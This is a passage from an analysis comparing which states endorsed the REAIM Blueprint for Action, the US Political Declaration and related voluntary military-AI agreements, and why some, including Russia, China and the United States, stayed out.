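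The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI helps only a little in identifying other reasons. The United Nations describes it as a consolidated summary of states' submissions, "without prejudice to their individual positions". The report records warnings against regulating too early and differing preferences about the forum, but such views were held both by governments that endorsed the Blueprint and by governments that did not.

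The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said "We will never have the whole world on board," according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). He also wrote on X that the world needed principles and agreements on military AI partly "to confront countries that break rules". A government that expected to be confronted had an obvious reason not to endorse the blueprint, however mild its current text.

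### Russia

The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so it does not belong among the roughly 30 non-endorsing states. Russia would almost certainly not have endorsed the Blueprint if invited. It voted against Resolution 79/239, which was milder than the Blueprint and came from within the UN, and it supported none of the 13 paragraphs.

According to Palayer and Bruun's summary, Russia explained that vote by arguing that the resolution would split discussion off from bodies such as the CCW expert group and pre-empt later regulation. It also objected that the text used unclear terms and criteria unknown to international law, and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states.

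Russia objects mainly to the word "responsible". In its 2025 submission to the UN, it described responsible use of AI as a concept promoted by Western states that lacks general support and a basis in international law. In a working paper (Russian Federation, 2026), it asks who decides whether a state's use is responsible, and by what criteria. It argues that the concept would give one group of countries "complete freedom of action" while holding back technology in "undesirable" ones. The question is a fair one to ask about the Blueprint, which never defines an "irresponsible actor". The accusation that REAIM's standards constrain some countries and free others is harder to defend, because the Blueprint lets every government judge its own conduct.

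Russia would also have found several of the Blueprint's provisions unacceptable as written. It considers existing law sufficient and wants to keep human rights law out of the discussion. It rejects terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" as subjective and non-legal, while the Blueprint calls for people to be able to understand, explain and trace what military AI produces. There is some common ground, since Russia accepts that an operator or a higher-level control system must be able to intervene and shut a weapon down, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force. But it insists that each state should choose its own forms of control.

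Russia calls the REAIM summits "destructive" and says they are used to prepare standards "within a narrow circle" to impose on everyone else. It wants governments to decide by consensus, with companies and civil society only advising, and favours the UN Disarmament Commission and the CCW expert group as forums. It opposes a new UN working group, citing the UN's shortage of money. The expert group works by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome it dislikes. This probably explains Russia's preference better than loyalty to the UN does, because Russia voted against UN Resolution 79/239, which it could not block.

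In its 2025 submission, Russia objects to talks that leave out major developers of AI-enabled weapons, "including the Russian Federation". An invitation to Seoul would have met that objection, but not its other objections about human rights law, explainability and the word "responsible" in REAIM's name.

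## How the record compares with 2023, the US declaration and 2026

Three other voluntary documents on military AI are similar enough to the Blueprint to compare with it: the Call to Action from the first REAIM summit, the US-led Political Declaration, and Pathways to Action from the third REAIM summit. In the table, "not on the list" means only that a state's name is missing. The state may have refused, not decided or not attended.

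| | Call to Action | Political Declaration | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2023 | February 2023, revised November 2023 | September 2024 | February 2026 |
| Sponsor | Netherlands, with South Korea | United States | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Endorsing states | 57 | 46 in November 2023, 58 by the end of 2024 | 61 at the summit, later 63 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 |
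| What they accept | Broad principles and more dialogue | Ten measures, which they commit to implement | 20 paragraphs, with commitments only to dialogue and cooperation | 21 recommendations, many on testing, training and oversight |
| United States | Endorsed | Launched it | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Not on the November 2023 list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| India | Not on the list | Had not endorsed by March 2024 | Did not endorse | Not on the list |
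| Israel | Not on the list | Had endorsed by 2025 | Did not endorse | Not on the list |
| Russia | Not on the list | Not on the November 2023 list | Not invited | Not on the list |

### The Call to Action

Endorsing the Call to Action committed governments to little. They agreed to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, a report on a British engineering institution's website. WebJosh's *REAIM summit over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action*, a repost of an account from the time, mentions nearly two dozen action points, including one on how to collect, use, share and archive data for AI systems. It also describes an agreement to set up what became the Global Commission on REAIM. Harjani thought the text was very broad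 and mainly meant to encourage further dialogue and bring interested parties together.

The Blueprint has about as many points but is more specific. Lee reported that its guidelines were more practical and that its additions included the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The list published by the Government of the Netherlands has 57 entries, slightly fewer than the "around 60" or "over 60" in press reports. It includes both China and the United States, and none of the other three documents has both countries' endorsement. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

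The two REAIM documents can be compared only in part because no full list of the Blueprint's endorsers is public. China and Malaysia endorsed in 2023 but not in 2024, while Brunei, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine did the reverse. There must be at least one more newcomer, because going from 57 endorsers to 61 after losing two takes six new ones. If other states also dropped out, still more must have joined, so the two lists could differ considerably despite their similar totals.

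Officials in Seoul told Lee that the Blueprint was more action-oriented than its 2023 predecessor, which might explain why China and Malaysia endorsed only the earlier document. But five other states endorsed the Blueprint even though they had not endorsed the milder 2023 text. Outreach probably mattered too, at least for Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own declaration at the summit in The Hague in February 2023. No other country publicly endorsed that version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. American officials then negotiated a revised text with other governments, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it.

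The revised text contains ten measures. Armed forces should adopt and implement the declaration's principles. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, and staff should exercise appropriate care. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits, and the training should reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking. Systems should have explicit, well-defined uses, and defence staff should be able to inspect the methods, data and documentation behind them. States should try to minimize unintended bias and take steps such as legal reviews to ensure lawful use. They should also test systems rigorously throughout their life cycles and have safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

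Some of these measures are narrower than they sound. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the measure on inspection covers only a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to audit anything. The declaration refers to "unintended" bias because armed forces may want some kinds of bias, for example in promotion software that favours candidates with language skills. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to the drafters' intent but not an independent assessment.

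States that endorse the US declaration also commit to implement its measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing them. This goes further than the Blueprint, because an endorsing government that never tested its military AI would be breaking its promise. But like the Blueprint, the declaration is not legally binding, and it provides no way to check what states do.

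#### The nuclear provision

Most of the changes in the November 2023 revision were small. For example, states would take "proactive" instead of "deliberate" steps against bias, and the methods used to develop a system had to be transparent as well as auditable. Depp also reports that the revision dropped a commitment to continue discussions, although the final text still contains one.

The removal of the provision on nuclear weapons mattered more. The February version called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using these weapons. Palayer and Bruun write that some states were reluctant to support the declaration because they thought this provision legitimized nuclear weapons. Depp similarly explains that a government would seem to accept the weapons by agreeing to constrain them.

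The provision reappeared in the Blueprint ten months later in almost the same words. The Blueprint's reservation about nuclear disarmament probably met the objection. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint with the provision in it, so the subject alone did not prevent broad support.

Depp had suggested another way to pursue the provision, through the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Depp also wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to make similar promises. Of those three, only Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint.

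#### Who endorsed the declaration

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 46 endorsing states, including the United States. Thirty-six of them also endorsed the Call to Action. The other ten were Albania, Austria, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join not China* described China as "notably absent". Norway, Poland and Switzerland were also absent, although all three had endorsed the Call to Action.

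By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the US declaration, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump on the endorsing states' first meeting. The meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries, so at least six of the countries present had not endorsed. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. According to Palayer and Bruun, the group on assurance deals with testing and safeguards against errors, the one on accountability with training and documentation, and the one on oversight with legal reviews, bias and supervision by senior officials.

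Palayer and Bruun put the total at 58 at the end of 2024. Only a few of the states that joined after the first 46 are identifiable. Depp mentions the Dominican Republic, and Bahrain had presumably endorsed before it took on a working group.

Israel also joined the US declaration. It had not done so when Depp wrote in March 2024, but it stated in its 2025 submission to the UN that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration. The date is uncertain, but the US count of endorsing states was 58 both at the end of 2024 and in March 2025, so Israel probably joined either before the end of 2024 or after March 2025.

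Israel endorsed the US declaration, so objections to general principles of responsible use are unlikely to have kept it from endorsing the Blueprint. The declaration contains detailed measures, and Israel's UN submission repeats several of them almost word for word. The Blueprint's nuclear paragraph is a more plausible obstacle, since the revised declaration has no equivalent. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons and might have wanted to avoid any text about decisions to use them. But Israel is also missing from the list of states that endorsed Pathways to Action, which has no nuclear provision. A preference for working in a group led by its closest ally would explain both absences.

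Pakistan, by contrast, endorsed the Blueprint and later Pathways to Action, but had not endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024. Norway, a NATO member, had not endorsed the declaration by then either, though it endorsed the Call to Action and Pathways to Action.

#### The declaration under the Trump administration

In 2025 the United States still presented the declaration as its main forum for discussing military AI with other governments. In its submission to the UN, published by UNODA, it counted 58 endorsing states and encouraged practical measures like those in the declaration. It also opposed any new regulatory process at the UN and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan.

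Two American statements from later that year do not mention the declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a UN committee in October, rejected global governance of AI and called American practice the "gold standard" for responsible military use. The *Explanation of vote* on that year's UN resolution on military AI used the same phrase. Both texts were mainly about the UN, so the omission is weak evidence that the administration had lost interest in the declaration. The administration's general approach has not changed much. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported in November that Washington still favoured voluntary guidelines over binding rules on autonomous weapons.

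### Pathways to Action

Support for REAIM fell sharply at the third summit, from 61 endorsements in Seoul to 35. Of the 85 states that attended, about two-fifths endorsed Pathways to Action on 5 February 2026, compared with about two-thirds in Seoul, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The number had risen to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had 45 names by July. These late endorsements make the decline look smaller than it was at the summit.

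In 2026, the United States was missing from a REAIM list of endorsing states for the first time, and China for the second. Waldersee writes as if China had also stayed out in 2023, but it endorsed that year's document.

#### Who joined and who dropped out

Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 33 had endorsed the Call to Action. The other 12 are Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Ukraine. At least four of these 12 had endorsed the Blueprint, so not all of them are new to REAIM.

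Twenty-four states on the 2023 list have not endorsed Pathways to Action:

- Seven are in the Middle East and North Africa: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen. Morocco is the only Arab state on both lists.
- Eight are NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.
- The remaining nine are Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Serbia and Zimbabwe.

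The comparison with the Blueprint is less complete. All of its 17 confirmed supporters except Brunei and the United States also endorsed Pathways to Action. But since the total fell from 61 to 45, at least 16 states must have endorsed the Blueprint and not its successor. At least 14 of those are states whose names were never published, so the confirmed supporters probably stayed with REAIM at a higher rate than the rest.

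#### Was the text too firm?

Pathways to Action is more concrete than the Blueprint. It recommends that states conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, report incidents and train personnel before they use a system in operations. It also encourages each government to designate an official to coordinate its work on responsible military AI, and suggests that states share information on their policies and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

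States can still easily qualify the recommendations. The document "invites" states and others to follow them "as applicable", and does not use the word "commit", which appears in the Blueprint. States need to share information only where doing so is consistent with national security. Under the document, systems that help commanders make decisions should support human judgement, not replace it, but the degree of human involvement can depend on the circumstances.

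The list of states that endorsed the Political Declaration helps test whether firmer wording put states off. Seven of the eight missing NATO members, all except Poland, were among the first 46 states to endorse it. They had already committed to legal reviews, training, testing and documentation, so similar recommendations in a REAIM document should not have been difficult for them to accept. The wording could have mattered more to the seven missing states in the Middle East and North Africa, none of which was on the declaration's first list. Some of them may simply not have gone to A Coruña.

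#### Politics and delay

Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to endorse joint documents. RSIS also cites a possible American annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating technology companies. This explanation fits Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia and had reason not to diverge from Washington. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed.

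Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but were unwilling to limit themselves if their adversaries did not. This could discourage any military power from endorsing, but it was just as true in 2024, when more states endorsed.

Timing probably contributed. RSIS notes that the summit was originally due in the second half of 2025 and thinks REAIM lost some momentum in the delay. It rejects the suggestion that the new UN discussions drew states away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both and meant them to complement each other. Even so, a foreign ministry with few specialists could have decided that the UN talks were enough.

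#### The United States and China

Waldersee reports no reason from Washington for its decision, and none is obvious from American policy. The administration objects to binding rules and to UN control over AI, but Pathways to Action is voluntary and comes from outside the UN. The United States had said it welcomed engagement outside the UN, and much of the document resembles the declaration that American officials had written.

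The United States may have disliked some passages of the document, which takes note of the 2025 UN resolution it had voted against and recommends that states exchange information about their oversight of military AI. A government that considers its own practice the gold standard may also have seen little point in endorsing someone else's. Before the summit began, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* said that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits. This makes a general change of policy a more likely explanation than an objection to a particular paragraph.

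Pathways to Action also leaves out human control over nuclear weapons. The Global Commission on REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject, and RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they use their arsenals. It notes that all of them voted against or abstained on the 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, so China and India, which did not vote against it, must have abstained. That reluctance explains the absence of a binding agreement, but it is a less convincing reason for dropping the Blueprint's voluntary wording, which four nuclear-armed states had accepted.

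The omission removed one possible reason for China to object, and the absence of a paragraph on "irresponsible actors" removed another. China still did not endorse the document, so it more likely objects to REAIM as a forum than to either paragraph. It may also have felt less pressure to endorse once the United States had stayed out.
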